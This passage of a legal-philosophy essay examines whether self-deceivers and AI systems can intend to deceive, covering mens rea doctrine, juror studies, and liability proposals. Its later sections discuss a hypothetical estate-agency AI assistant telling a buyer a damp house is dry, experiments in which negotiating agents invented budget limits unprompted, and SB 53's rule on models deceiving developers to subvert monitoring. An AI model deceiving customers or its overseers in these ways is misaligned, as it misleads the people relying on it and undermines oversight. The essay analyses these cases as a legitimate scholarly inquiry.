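The two reasons have different implications for self-deception. A person who has talked herself out of a well-founded suspicion may be as culpable as one who keeps it and avoids checking. But she does not in effect know the fact, because she now believes the opposite. A wilfully blind defendant must still have her suspicion, because it is her reason for avoiding the evidence. The doctrine would therefore describe Sam's state of mind better on the evening he turned on the television instead of thinking about his wife's possible affair than weeks later, if by then he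 was convinced that she was faithful.

In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court returned to what defendants themselves believe. Pharmacies had offered discounts through various programmes while reporting their higher retail prices to Medicare and Medicaid as their "usual and customary" charges. The False Claims Act applies only to people who submit false claims "knowingly". A lower court had found for the pharmacies because "usual and customary" was ambiguous, and a reasonable person could have read it in a way that made their claims true.

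The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning. There was evidence that the pharmacies believed their discounted prices were their usual ones and tried to hide those discounts. If so, it did not matter that somebody else could have made an honest mistake. The Act covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, and each depends on what the defendant was thinking when it submitted the claim, not afterwards.

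This rule prevents a defendant from relying on an innocent explanation it thought of later. For the same reason, if Dana eventually realised what she had been doing, that would not make her earlier statements fraudulent. The Court also described deliberate ignorance more broadly than in *Global-Tech*, since awareness of a "substantial risk" is enough. But a person with no suspicion at all still does not meet the definition.

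### Complete self-deception as a defence

Under the *Model Penal Code*, complete self-deception is a defence to most crimes. A mistake about the facts excuses a defendant if it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires. For an offence requiring purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the mistake need not be reasonable, and the text sets no condition on how the defendant came to make it.

Whether Dana could use this defence depends on how thoroughly she has deceived herself. On Mele's account of lingering suspicion, she might believe the house is dry but also think there is a significant chance that it isn't. Her belief would defeat a charge that required knowledge of the damp, but by covering the wall she would be consciously disregarding a risk. If she instead held two contradictory beliefs, as Marcus thinks Gil does, the exception in section 2.02(7) would give no clear answer, because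 she would actually believe both that there was damp and that there wasn't. The prosecution would then have to argue that she was "aware" of something she could not bring to mind, which strains the ordinary meaning of the word.

If Dana hid the damp deliberately at her first few viewings and later came to believe her own story, she could be guilty of defrauding the early buyers but not the later ones.

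The most obvious objection to the defence is that it rewards people who are good at fooling themselves. Suppose two agents read the same survey and hide the same wall. One feels uneasy about it, while the other persuades herself that there is nothing to hide. Only the uneasy agent has committed a crime, although she has been more honest with herself.

The Code does not always excuse defendants for ignorance they brought on themselves. If a person gets drunk and misses a risk he would have noticed sober, section 2.08 treats him as aware of it for offences of recklessness. A legislature could write a similar rule for self-deception. But people who drink usually choose to do so knowing that alcohol will make them less careful. If self-deception is typically biased thinking without a plan, there may be no comparable earlier choice to blame.

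The defence of actual belief is also useful in practice because it makes prosecutors prove that the defendant was not simply wrong. Without it, they might accuse any mistaken seller of having secretly known, since most mistakes that benefit a defendant could look motivated in hindsight.

Legislatures can more safely hold people like Dana liable by requiring the defendant's belief to be reasonable. In *DPP v Morgan* (1975), the House of Lords held that a man who honestly believed that a woman was consenting was not guilty of rape, however unreasonable his belief. The Sexual Offences Act 2003 changed this, so that only a reasonable belief in consent is a defence. A court applying such a rule does not have to find out whether the belief came from stupidity, wishful thinking or a hidden plan. But the rule would treat Dana like an agent who had simply forgotten the survey, even though Dana remembers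 it with buyers who already know what it contains.

### Whether a guilty mind can be unconscious

Some philosophers would go further and acquit negligent people as well. Neil Levy argues that we are morally responsible only for actions produced by mental states we are consciously aware of. Sifferd points out in *Unconscious Mens Rea* that courts routinely hold people responsible for harm caused by states that are not conscious in Levy's sense. If Levy is right, many people convicted of negligence do not deserve punishment, which is a problem for those who support the Code's appeal to retribution.

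The law can punish people for negligence even when they were unaware of a risk, but this does not show that it recognises unconscious purposes. A driver who forgets that a child is in the back of a hot car has no hidden aim of leaving the child there. If courts convicted Dana of negligence, it would be for what she failed to remember, not for whatever made her borrow the bookcase.

The standard defence of holding people responsible for negligence appeals to their capacities. *Responsibility without consciousness* (Lacey, 2015) describes Hart's work as resting on the idea that people are responsible if they can understand the considerations relevant to their actions and can control what they do. Someone can have both capacities and fail to use them. It is unclear whether Dana has the first. She can read a survey and understand what damp does to a house, but something may be stopping her from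 applying that understanding to this house.

Antony Duff instead defines recklessness by the indifference to other people that a person's conduct displays, and a defendant can be so indifferent that they don't notice a risk. A court that accepted this could call Dana reckless without deciding what she was aware of. Defenders of the usual definition reply that awareness matters morally in its own right. A person who is aware of a risk goes ahead despite having a reason to stop, whereas Dana never had to reject such a reason.

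The debate also depends on what "conscious" means. *Consciousness and Cognitive Mens Rea* (Greenberg, 2026) argues that we must distinguish the senses of the word before we can properly ask how consciousness matters to criminal responsibility. The paper focuses on offences that require a defendant to know, believe or be aware of something, and asks whether that state must be conscious.

Courts cannot sensibly require the defendant to have been thinking of his aim at the time. A shop assistant who has short-changed customers for twenty years may do it while planning his lunch, and no judge would acquit him on that ground. Like the veteran poker player, he could say at once what he was doing. Courts also do not investigate whether having an intention feels like anything. The Code's "conscious object" therefore most plausibly means an aim that the defendant could readily recognise and take into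 account. That is close to Block's access consciousness, and it would usually make the aim reportable. In this sense, the law requires the defendant to be able to report the aim, whether or not he ever has.

Donnelly-Lazarov (2017), in *Intention in Criminal Law*, makes a more radical criticism, drawing on non-observational knowledge, the central idea in Anscombe's account. She argues that courts find it hard to answer "Did the defendant intend X?" because intention is not what the law takes it to be. If Anscombe is right, jurors should ask which descriptions of her action Dana would have accepted without needing evidence, rather than look for a separate mental event behind her conduct.

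### Whether jurors can tell the levels apart

Shen and colleagues tested how well ordinary Americans can apply the Code's definitions. They wrote 30 short stories, each in five versions, about a man called John who causes harm. In one story, John throws a drinks can at a concert and breaks someone's nose. In one version he wants to hurt somebody, in another he is practically certain that he will, and so on down to one in which he is not at fault. The 201 participants had the definitions in front of them and chose the level that best matched each story they read.

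Ginther and colleagues repeated the test with reworded definitions in *The Language of Mens Rea*. The stories in both studies stated what John was thinking, which no witness can do at a trial. In *Decoding Guilty Minds*, Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2018) therefore gave people only evidence of his thoughts. They also asked about circumstances, such as whether John knew there were drugs in his car, rather than the results of his actions.

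| Percentage who chose the intended level | Shen and colleagues (2011) | Ginther and colleagues (2014) | Ginther and colleagues (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 78 | 81 | Not tested |
| Knowledge | 50 | 53 | 81 |
| Recklessness | 40 | 47 | 40 |
| Negligence | 48 | 63 | 53 |
| No fault | 88 | 78 | 74 |

Guessing would have been right about 20% of the time in the first two studies. People recognised purpose fairly well but found it very hard to tell recklessness from knowledge about results. In the 2011 study, slightly more people described the reckless John as acting knowingly (42%) than as acting recklessly. This mistake can add many years to a defendant's sentence. In Colorado at that time, a knowing killing carried a mandatory sentence of 16 to 48 years, while a reckless one carried two to six years and could end in probation.

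When the 2014 study replaced "realizes it is very likely" that harm will occur with "realizes there is some risk", correct answers for that phrase rose from 42% to 70%. Even so, people identified recklessness only 59% of the time at best. They also saw little moral difference between knowing and reckless harm. With the reworded definitions, they gave knowing harm an average punishment of 4.9 and reckless harm 4.8, compared with 5.7 for purposeful harm and 3.4 for negligent harm.

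Mott and Solomon found that the answer also depends on which other levels the jury hears about. In their story, Joseph flees from the police in a stolen car, drives the wrong way down a highway and kills another driver. When people could choose only between "knowingly" and "not knowingly", 73% chose "knowingly", but only 17% did when "recklessly" was also an option. People might simply have picked the best label available, so Mott and Solomon next asked separate yes-or-no questions. When asked only about knowledge, 58% said Joseph caused the death knowingly, compared with 34% when also asked about recklessness. Mentioning recklessness in the judge's instructions, without asking about it, reduced the figure from 57% to 44%.

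The 2018 study is the most relevant to Dana because its jurors had to infer what John was aware of. In the version of the drugs story meant to show negligence, John's uncle, who is known to spend time with drug dealers, gives him a gift-wrapped package and says it is a birthday present. Across all the stories of this type, 36% of answers credited John with recklessness or knowledge and 11% treated him as blameless, so people who misjudged an unaware defendant usually credited him with too much awareness. Dana had read the survey, which is stronger evidence of awareness than a suspicious uncle, and she treated informed buyers differently. A jury would probably conclude she knew about the damp and was lying about it. Complete self-deception may therefore be a valid legal defence that few defendants could persuade a jury to believe.

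These participants answered alone and online, and a real jury might reason more carefully after discussing the evidence. But many participants also seemed willing to convict without proof of awareness. When Ginther and colleagues gave people a statute that mentioned no state of mind, about two in three found John guilty even in the stories written to show negligence. Some may have assumed he suspected the truth, while others may have thought he deserved punishment for not suspecting it.

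## Whose state of mind counts when an AI system misleads

Jurors who try Dana have to judge only one person's state of mind. Suppose instead that her agency's AI assistant, which has the survey on file, tells a buyer that the house is dry. He buys it, finds the damp and sues for deceit. Under *Derry v Peek*, he must prove that whoever made the statement did not honestly believe it. The agency's owner never read the survey and never told the assistant to hide anything. The company that trained the model knows nothing about the house. The assistant may have intended to deceive him, but he can't sue it because it is not a legal person.

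English judges faced a similar problem in *Armstrong v Strain* (1952). An estate agent made a false statement about a bungalow, not knowing about the defects that made it false. The owner knew about the defects but did not know the agent had made the statement. The Court of Appeal refused to combine the agent's words with the owner's knowledge, because two innocent states of mind do not add up to a dishonest one. American courts sometimes combine what different employees know to convict a company. Even that may not help the buyer, since perhaps only the AI assistant had processed the survey's findings.

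### Holding people to reasonable care

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would usually not look for a guilty mind. They think current AI programs lack human-like intentions, and compare them to agents who create risks while acting for someone else. They would require the people who design, train and use the programs to take reasonable care to reduce those risks.

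Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. Someone asks a language model to list a person's crimes, and it invents some. If the victim is a public figure, American law requires "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask this about a model. They would treat the model as a defectively designed product and ask whether its designers had chosen the training data carefully, tested it, installed filters and warned users. A human user who publishes the list has intentions, so the ordinary rules still largely apply to him.

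Ayres and Balkin's best argument is that a program has no freedom of speech to lose, so there is no reason to give it the protection people get when courts consider their state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man accused of making threats online had some awareness that his messages were threatening. Otherwise, people unsure where the line falls might not say things they have every right to say. Ayres and Balkin add that a business should not face a lower standard just because it has replaced an employee with software.

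The argument is weaker for the people behind the program, who can be deterred from releasing something useful. Ayres and Balkin think a negligence standard is flexible enough to avoid this. Another problem is that reasonable care does not distinguish an assistant that misreads a survey from one that hides it. The buyers in both cases may deserve the same compensation, but the developer has very different faults to fix.

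Where the law does require intention, Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Like Ashton's definition, this presumption counts side effects as intended. It may allocate losses fairly, but a finding based on it would not be evidence that the system had deceived anyone.

### Attributing the system's aim to people

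Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, take intent more seriously but regard it as a legal tool for allocating responsibility, not a description of anyone's inner life. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man claimed he was joking when he signed a contract to sell his farm. The court held him to it because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also convict companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay conclude that a court can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the person or company the system acts for. American law already holds employers and other principals liable for misrepresentations by human agents who appear to have their authority. The buyer could then cite the assistant's aim to recover his money from the agency.

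Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to test whether AI agents behave in ways that courts treat as signs of intention. In the first, an agent had to build a web service with a login system while the researchers disrupted its work with missing software, permission errors, blocked connections and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent rarely just repeated a failed command, and it never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. It succeeded more often when all four problems struck at once than when the disruption was mild, apparently because it dropped the broken tools and started over with a different approach.

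In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence in 100 sessions. One agent's goals were low costs, flexibility and access to the source code, while the other's were revenue and protection for its intellectual property. Every session ended in agreement. Although nobody had told the agents to bluff, they made extreme opening offers and invented budget limits. Gervais and Nay call this misrepresentation consistent but do not say how often it occurred.

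The first experiment shows that an agent will look for new means when the old ones fail, and prompting that search is one role of a plan. It is weaker evidence of commitment, because the agent had one assigned goal and no tempting alternative. The second is closer to deception, since an invented budget limit is useful only if the other side believes it. But such tactics are common in writing about negotiation, and the agents may have been following a familiar script. To test this, the researchers could have told an agent that its counterpart already knew the real budget. The programming agent Claude Code also designed, ran and first evaluated the experiments with little human steering, which is another reason to replicate them.

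Gervais and Nay propose that courts weigh five factors. The last column applies them to the agency's assistant.

| Factor | What favours treating the conduct as intentional | The assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The system chooses its own means | Yes, since nobody scripted its answers |
| Persistence | It adapts to obstacles and keeps its objective | Unknown until someone blocks its usual evasion |
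| Reliance | Its designers made it likely to win trust | Yes, if it presents itself as an expert on the house |
| Opacity | Nobody can reconstruct why it acted | Probably |
| Setting | The stakes are high or the users vulnerable | High stakes, but most buyers are not especially vulnerable |

Of the five factors, only autonomy and persistence bear on whether the assistant had an aim. Opacity is an odd factor to include, because not knowing why a system did something is no evidence that it did it on purpose. It makes more sense as a rule of proof, under which a court may reasonably draw conclusions against a company that controls a system and can't explain what it did.

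Gervais and Nay accept that an AI system's conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law, where they would look at the human decision to release the system. A company that knows its agents bluff, and uses them where bluffing could do serious harm, may be reckless. If it refuses to test them, it may be wilfully blind. This is plausible, but knowing that AI agents sometimes exaggerate their budgets does not make a manager aware that one of them will conceal damp.

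### Making the system itself liable

Some scholars would hold the system itself responsible. In 2010 Gabriel Hallevy argued that there is no good reason to exempt an AI system that meets both requirements of an offence, an act and a mental state. The law already punishes companies, and courts could adapt penalties to software, for instance by ordering its deletion. A more practical argument is that the buyer might otherwise have nobody to sue, because everyone involved may have taken reasonable care. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

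Gervais and Nay reply that a system cannot be punished, deterred or shamed, and that any money it paid would ultimately come from its developer or user. The system could also reappear as a different "person". Compulsory insurance or a compensation fund could pay the buyer without holding the system liable. Their point about deterrence needs qualifying, since training does change what a model does. But a developer can retrain a model without a court convicting it, so liability for the model adds little.

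History also counts against treating personhood as a solution. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan notes that the law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. They have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could question, punish or replace. Making an AI system a legal person would not by itself provide such a human. This may soon matter, because according to Gervais and Nay, several American states already allow an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. The buyer could sue such a company, but the only state of mind a court could find might be the AI system's.

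A more modest proposal is to give AI agents legal duties. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* contrasts this with a "fictive" approach, in which the test is whether a human who did the same things would have broken the law. The fictive approach fits how people talk, but AI agents may "think" and act so differently from humans that the comparison is hard to make, especially for deceit, where the court would have to decide what the imaginary human was thinking. A duty not to deceive would still need a definition of deception that fits AI, but a legislature could make the developer, rather than the system, liable for breaches.

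### Quoine v B2C2 and the programmer's knowledge

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when two programs make a contract. The case was about mistake, not deceit, but it raised the same difficulty. Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that supplied most of the exchange's prices, so offers began to run out. The exchange then calculated that two customers might be unable to repay their loans, and automatically bought the currency ether for them at the best price available.

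That price came from a program written by Maxime Boonen, the director of a trading firm called B2C2. The program fell back on 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too little market data. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin, so B2C2 sold ether at roughly 250 times the market price in 13 trades. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the customers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 knew, or ought to have known. But no human at B2C2 knew of the trades until they were over, so the trial judge and four of the five appeal judges looked to the state of mind of Boonen, who wrote the program. The Court of Appeal asked whether, when he wrote it, he knew or should have known that only a mistaken person would ever accept the price, and whether he was trying to exploit that mistake. It would also have counted anything he learned later, up to the time of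 the trades. At trial, in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the Singapore International Commercial Court judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to protect his firm when the market dried up. The judge considered this "opportunistic" but not "sinister", so the contracts stood.

The judges relied on the fact that Boonen's program was deterministic, which they defined as always giving the same output for the same input. A developer can also run a language model this way, so determinism doesn't separate the two. The important difference is that Boonen's program, as the court also remarked, did just what he had programmed it to do. He chose the price of 10 bitcoin and could explain why, whereas nobody chose a rule that the assistant should tell uninformed buyers the house is dry. If training produced such a rule, a court that looks for the programmer's reason will find none, and the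 agency will win every time. The trial judge expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence that might have "a mind of its own".

Part of the majority's approach could still work. The Court of Appeal did not expect programmers to foresee the details of a mistake, and asked only about its type. A court could similarly ask whether a developer knew that rewarding a model for sales tends to make it mislead customers, and meant to profit from this. It could also ask whether the agency read the transcripts, saw what was happening and left the assistant running.

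In his dissent, Jonathan Mance asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades. Boonen himself emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and would have let Quoine undo the trades. His test is easy to apply to trained systems because it doesn't depend on how the program works. A reasonable estate agent who read the assistant's answer beside the survey would see at once that the buyer had been misled. That is a good reason to let the buyer out of the contract, but it doesn't show that anyone at the agency was dishonest.

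### What recent laws say about intent

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act (2024) bans selling or using an AI system that deploys "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This ban applies only if the techniques also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

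The words "or the effect" mean that nobody has to have intended the distortion, and under the Act's preamble, the provider or user need not have intended significant harm either. It is unclear whether "purposefully" applies only to "manipulative" or also to "deceptive", and the article does not specify whose purpose counts. If no human purpose is necessary, an agency could break the law by using an assistant whose evasions nobody planned. The Act largely leaves compensation to other laws, as Gervais and Nay point out, and the European Commission has withdrawn a proposed directive on liability for AI.

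California's SB 53 (2025) attributes deception to the model itself. Developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state, including when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The incident must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception does not count. The wording implies that the deception serves a purpose, but does not require the model to be aware of that purpose or to have written it down. A legislature can adopt such a broad rule because it leads to a report rather than a conviction. The rule would not cover the assistant, which deceived a buyer rather than its developer.

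SB 53 also uses the fictive approach. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes certain large-scale harms from a model acting without meaningful human oversight, if a human who did the same thing would have committed a crime such as theft by false pretence. A human commits that crime only with an intent to defraud, and SB 53 provides no method for deciding what the hypothetical human intended. Its rule for developers' own statements is more conventional. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

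*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposal in Congress that would go further. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Someone harmed by a model's false statement might then need to prove what the model did and how it harmed him, but not that anyone meant to deceive him. Whether this would help the buyer could depend on whether a customer who talks to the assistant counts as a third party.

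## Moral responsibility for conduct the agent cannot explain

A legislature can make a developer pay for harm that nobody intended, but neither having to pay nor acting intentionally makes someone morally to blame. A woman who tells a violent man that her sister has left town deceives him intentionally, and most people would praise her for it. People can also deserve blame for what they did not intend. A man who forgets to collect his daughter from school doesn't leave her there intentionally, but she may fairly blame him. So even if Dana intends to mislead her buyers, that doesn't settle whether she deserves blame for an aim she would sincerely deny.

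### Levy's case for awareness

Neil Levy makes the fullest argument that she doesn't. In his 2014 book, *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, he argues that people are responsible for an act only if they are conscious of the facts that give it its moral character. For Dana, the main fact is that her buyers will think a damp house is dry. By "conscious" Levy means something close to Block's access consciousness. Volkov (2016), in *The “Consciousness Thesis” and Moral Responsibility in Neil Levy’s Research*, describes it as covering information that affects what the agent does and that she can report in words.

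Levy relies on the global workspace theory of consciousness, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely among its specialised systems, including those for planning, memory, speech and emotion. The person can then weigh what she is doing against everything else she values. If she is not conscious of a morally important fact about her conduct, Levy argues, she has too little control over the moral side of what she does, because that fact cannot affect most of her thinking. Her conduct also reveals little about her as a person, since most of her values could not influence it.

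King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, reject this view but explain how Levy applies it. For Levy, the information must be guiding the person's behaviour, and many ordinary cues must be enough to bring it to mind. He imagines a woman who forgets her wedding anniversary and arranges to go out with friends. While dressing, she picks a necklace because her husband gave it to her on their first anniversary. She has registered the date at some level, but a week of seeing her husband and their wedding photographs has not reminded her of it. Levy denies that her choice of necklace makes her responsible for forgetting.

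### A killing during sleep

Levy's most dramatic example is a Canadian case, *R. v. Parks* (1992). Early on 24 May 1987, Kenneth Parks drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home, killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and seriously injured his father-in-law. He then drove to a police station and said that he had just killed two people. Parks had lost his job for stealing about $30,000 from his employer, but his parents-in-law had supported him, and he was due to have supper with them that day. Five expert witnesses testified that he had been sleepwalking, and the prosecution called nobody to contradict them. The jury acquitted him of murder, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal.

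In *Irresponsible Brains?*, Levy agrees with the verdict. Screams, blood and his mother-in-law's terrified face would normally have stopped Parks, but that information could not reach the mechanisms controlling his actions. He could drive because he had practised until it was routine, but he could not ask himself whether he valued what he was doing.

The judges reasoned instead that Parks, who was sleepwalking, had not acted voluntarily and so had not committed the prohibited act, whatever his state of mind. They therefore did not decide whether someone who acts voluntarily must also be aware of what makes the act wrong.

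King and Carruthers offer another explanation, that Parks's actions bypassed his values completely because most of the brain regions used for making decisions and evaluating outcomes are inactive in sleepwalkers. The case has the same weakness as Bayne's example of the anarchic hand. Sleep had removed both Parks's awareness and his ability to evaluate what he was doing, and either loss might be the reason he is excused. Dana is a better test because her aim may be hidden from her while the rest of her mind works normally.

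### Huckleberry Finn, a birthday and a dog

Several philosophers think people can deserve praise or blame without the awareness that Levy requires. Nomy Arpaly's best-known example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who is helping Jim escape from slavery when he meets men hunting for runaways. Huck believes he ought to hand Jim over but can't bring himself to do it, and he tells the men that the person on his raft is white. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise. Shepherd and Levy (2020) explain in *Consciousness and Morality* that, on her view, Huck acts well although he is not conscious of what makes his action right, at least not under the right description.

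Huck knows that he is deceiving the men, though, and would disown only his good reason for doing so. His case suggests that people can deserve credit for motives they do not recognise, but it is not an example of an unacknowledged intention to deceive.

The agent in Angela Smith's example is aware of even less. A woman forgets a friend's birthday and doesn't realise she ought to ring, yet Smith considers her blameworthy. Smith holds people responsible for attitudes that reflect their judgements about what matters, and forgetting the birthday may reflect how little the friend matters to the woman.

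George Sher defends a similar conclusion in *Who Knew? Responsibility Without Awareness* (2009). In one of his examples, an owner forgets that her dog is in the car on a hot day. A defender of Levy might trace her blame to an earlier conscious choice, such as taking the dog on errands. But King and Carruthers point out that forgetting the dog is worse than bringing it along, so the earlier choice cannot account for all the blame. If she should have set a reminder but forgot, her blame for that lapse needs explaining too.

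Shepherd and Levy reply that a person who forgets has no chance to compare what she is doing with what she cares about. This is a good answer to Smith. An exhausted woman may forget the birthday of a friend she loves, and when she apologizes, she may be expressing regret at hurting her friend rather than admitting that she didn't care.

### Evaluation outside awareness

King and Carruthers argue that the mind can evaluate information before it becomes conscious. At a noisy party, a guest absorbed in one conversation may hear her name in another. Part of her mind had been monitoring the other conversations and judged her name important enough to interrupt her. Similarly, the woman who forgot her anniversary may have registered the date but given it too little weight to bring it to mind, in which case her lapse would reflect her priorities. King and Carruthers would be more lenient if she had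 been preoccupied with urgent work than with her fantasy football team.

Some parents who leave a child in a hot car may have unconsciously registered that the child was there and treated a late meeting as more pressing. King and Carruthers accept the unsettling consequence that such parents may have lacked proper concern at that moment, though not if the thought of the danger was never active. Usually nobody can tell which happened. Attention also depends on tiredness and habit, so it is an unreliable guide to what a parent values.

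*Moral Responsibility and Consciousness* (2012) argues from evidence in cognitive science that no conscious state plays the causal role of a decision, a judgement or an evaluation. If responsibility required such conscious states, people might not be responsible for anything, so the paper concludes that a theory of responsibility should not depend on them. Levy's *Consciousness, Implicit Attitudes and Moral Responsibility* (2011) says the claim about conscious states rests on Carruthers's view that people learn about their own attitudes by interpreting themselves, not by introspection.

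Levy's 2014 view largely avoids this problem, because it requires an agent to be aware of facts about the act, not of her own decisions. An agent might know that the wardrobe hides damp but sincerely believe she put it there only to balance the room. She is mistaken about her aim, but she knows the fact that makes her conduct wrong, so Levy's condition would not excuse her. Even on his account, then, a person can be to blame for something she does with an aim she doesn't acknowledge.

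Neuroscience provides a weaker reason to think that responsibility would disappear. In a 2008 experiment by Soon and colleagues, brain activity predicted an average of seven seconds ahead, with about 60% accuracy, which of two buttons people would press. Shepherd and Levy reply that if people couldn't respond to anything in the seven seconds before they acted, nobody could drive a car. The activity more likely reflected an inclination than a final decision. Levy does accept that his condition would excuse people more often than they expect, and Caruso (2015) draws the same conclusion in *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility*.

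### Implicit bias

Implicit biases are feelings or stereotypes that influence people who would consciously reject them. An employer who believes in equality may turn down a black applicant because he "doesn't feel right for the job".

Whether he is to blame depends partly on what such a bias is. In *Implicit bias and moral responsibility*, Levy describes implicit attitudes as "patchy endorsements", which are less than beliefs. In *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, he suspects that people who blame the biased employer are really picturing someone with a hidden racist belief. Carruthers thinks that many implicit stereotypes are beliefs, of the same general kind as "mosquitoes bite". On his view, a belief in fairness or a fear of criticism keeps people from expressing them. In support, he and King cite evidence that people's stated attitudes move closer to their implicit ones when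 they have to answer quickly.

King and Carruthers add that the employer may be to blame even if his bias is only an association between ideas, because hiring involves plenty of conscious thought and he has misjudged the applicant. They think he deserves less blame than an employer who reflects and then decides not to hire black people. This seems right, but it mainly supports blaming him for judging badly when he could have been more careful. A low score on a test of implicit attitudes would be a poor basis for blame, since one meta-analysis found that such attitudes have only minor effects on behaviour. Defenders of the tests answer that small effects add up over many decisions.

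The biased employer, like the shoppers who chose the right-hand stockings, need not have a hidden aim, but Dana may have a plan to keep buyers ignorant.

### How much blame Dana deserves

Dana fails Levy's test. Her information about the damp guides what she does with the furniture, but it does not come to mind even when she is asked directly about damp. Levy would have to excuse her, unless she first hid the damp knowingly and so was indirectly responsible for the habit.

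His reasons fit Dana less well than they fit Parks. Parks did not respond to screams, whereas Dana adapts to obstacles and to what each buyer knows, so she has considerable control over whether buyers learn about the damp. But she seems unable to compare her aim with her belief in honesty. If she avoids thinking about her aim because seeing herself as a cheat would pain her, that is also some evidence that she values honesty, though not enough to stop her.

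Dana probably deserves some blame, but less than an agent who knowingly hides the damp. King and Carruthers similarly compare someone who chooses each word of an insult to cause the most pain with someone who snaps the same words after a hard day. How much blame Dana deserves should also depend on what she does when a buyer shows her the record of her viewings. If she refuses to look at it, she can no longer say she had no reason to suspect anything.

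### Whether excusing unaware liars rewards self-deception

Some people would blame unaware deceivers on more practical grounds, because excusing them rewards people who are good at fooling themselves. The same reason counts against self-deception as a legal defence. A £50 fine doesn't deter people from something that earns them £100, and people have even less reason to check their own thinking for convenient mistakes if they face no penalty for making them.

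The blogger Scott Alexander takes the other side in "Against Lie Inflation", reserving "lie" for statements the speaker knows to be false. Motivated reasoning is so common that a broader definition would make liars of nearly everyone, and calling someone a liar would then convey very little. The broader definition would also invite accusations that nobody can check, because the accused could not rebut them by showing he was sincere.

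Alexander is right about the word, but his worry about checking also applies to the narrow definition, because Dana's buyers cannot see whether she knew about the damp when she spoke. Accusers could reduce the problem by pointing to a pattern like the bare wall on Friday, the kind of evidence that supporters of "algorithmic intent" look for. An accusation based only on how convenient someone's belief is should carry little weight.

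The incentive argument is most convincing as a reason to blame people for not checking. A threat of blame can't directly deter Dana from pursuing an aim she doesn't know she has, but it can give her a reason to reread the survey before she says the house is dry. Her buyers can criticise her for not rereading it without calling her a liar or establishing what she knew. They would need evidence of her aim to accuse her of deceiving them.

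### Whether people blame machines

In experiments, people readily apply many of these judgements to artificial agents. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) analysed answers from 333 people in the United States. Each read about Ken, a hotel receptionist, who was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot able to make its own decisions. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want anyone to disturb her, so he tells a guest that she isn't in the hotel. In half the stories, his statement happens to be true because she has just gone out.

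| | Human Ken | Robot Ken |
|---|---|---|
| Said Ken lied when his statement was false | 92% | 92% |
| Said Ken lied when it was accidentally true | 75% | 64% |

The difference in the second row could be due to chance. In every version, at least about three-quarters of participants thought Ken intended to deceive the guest, although they attributed this intention less readily to the robot when its statement was true. They blamed the robot about as much as the man. But the story told participants what Ken thought even when he was a robot, so the results show how people would judge a robot that had beliefs, not whether they think existing machines have any.

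Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested recklessness rather than lying, with 513 participants. In their story, Jarvis uses a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Jarvis is an employee, a company or a robot, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Then either dry weather makes the pollution severe and many people fall ill, or rain dilutes it and nobody does. Each participant read one of the 12 versions and gave ratings from 1 to 7.

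Jarvis's knowledge affected blame far more than the kind of agent Jarvis was. Participants considered the action about equally wrong for all three agents and credited them with similar knowledge. The robot received somewhat less blame than the others in three of the four situations. Surprisingly, people blamed it less when the pollution made people ill than when it harmed nobody. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when there are victims, people look for a responsible human. This result needs replicating, since the difference was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it didn't.

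Stuart and Kneer also asked participants whether Jarvis "knew" in scare quotes, merely "had information" or was "aware". Participants did not favour these phrases for the robot any more than for the man, which the researchers take as evidence that participants meant "knew" literally. But participants rated each phrase separately and could agree with all of them, so they never had to choose between a literal and a metaphorical description. In another study, researchers asked people directly whether a particular robot had a mind, and about 60% said no.

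Blaming machines may also leave people with less blame than they deserve. Stuart and Kneer, citing their earlier paper *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), report that the more people blame an AI system, the less they blame its owners, users or designers.

### Why an intentional deceiver might not deserve blame

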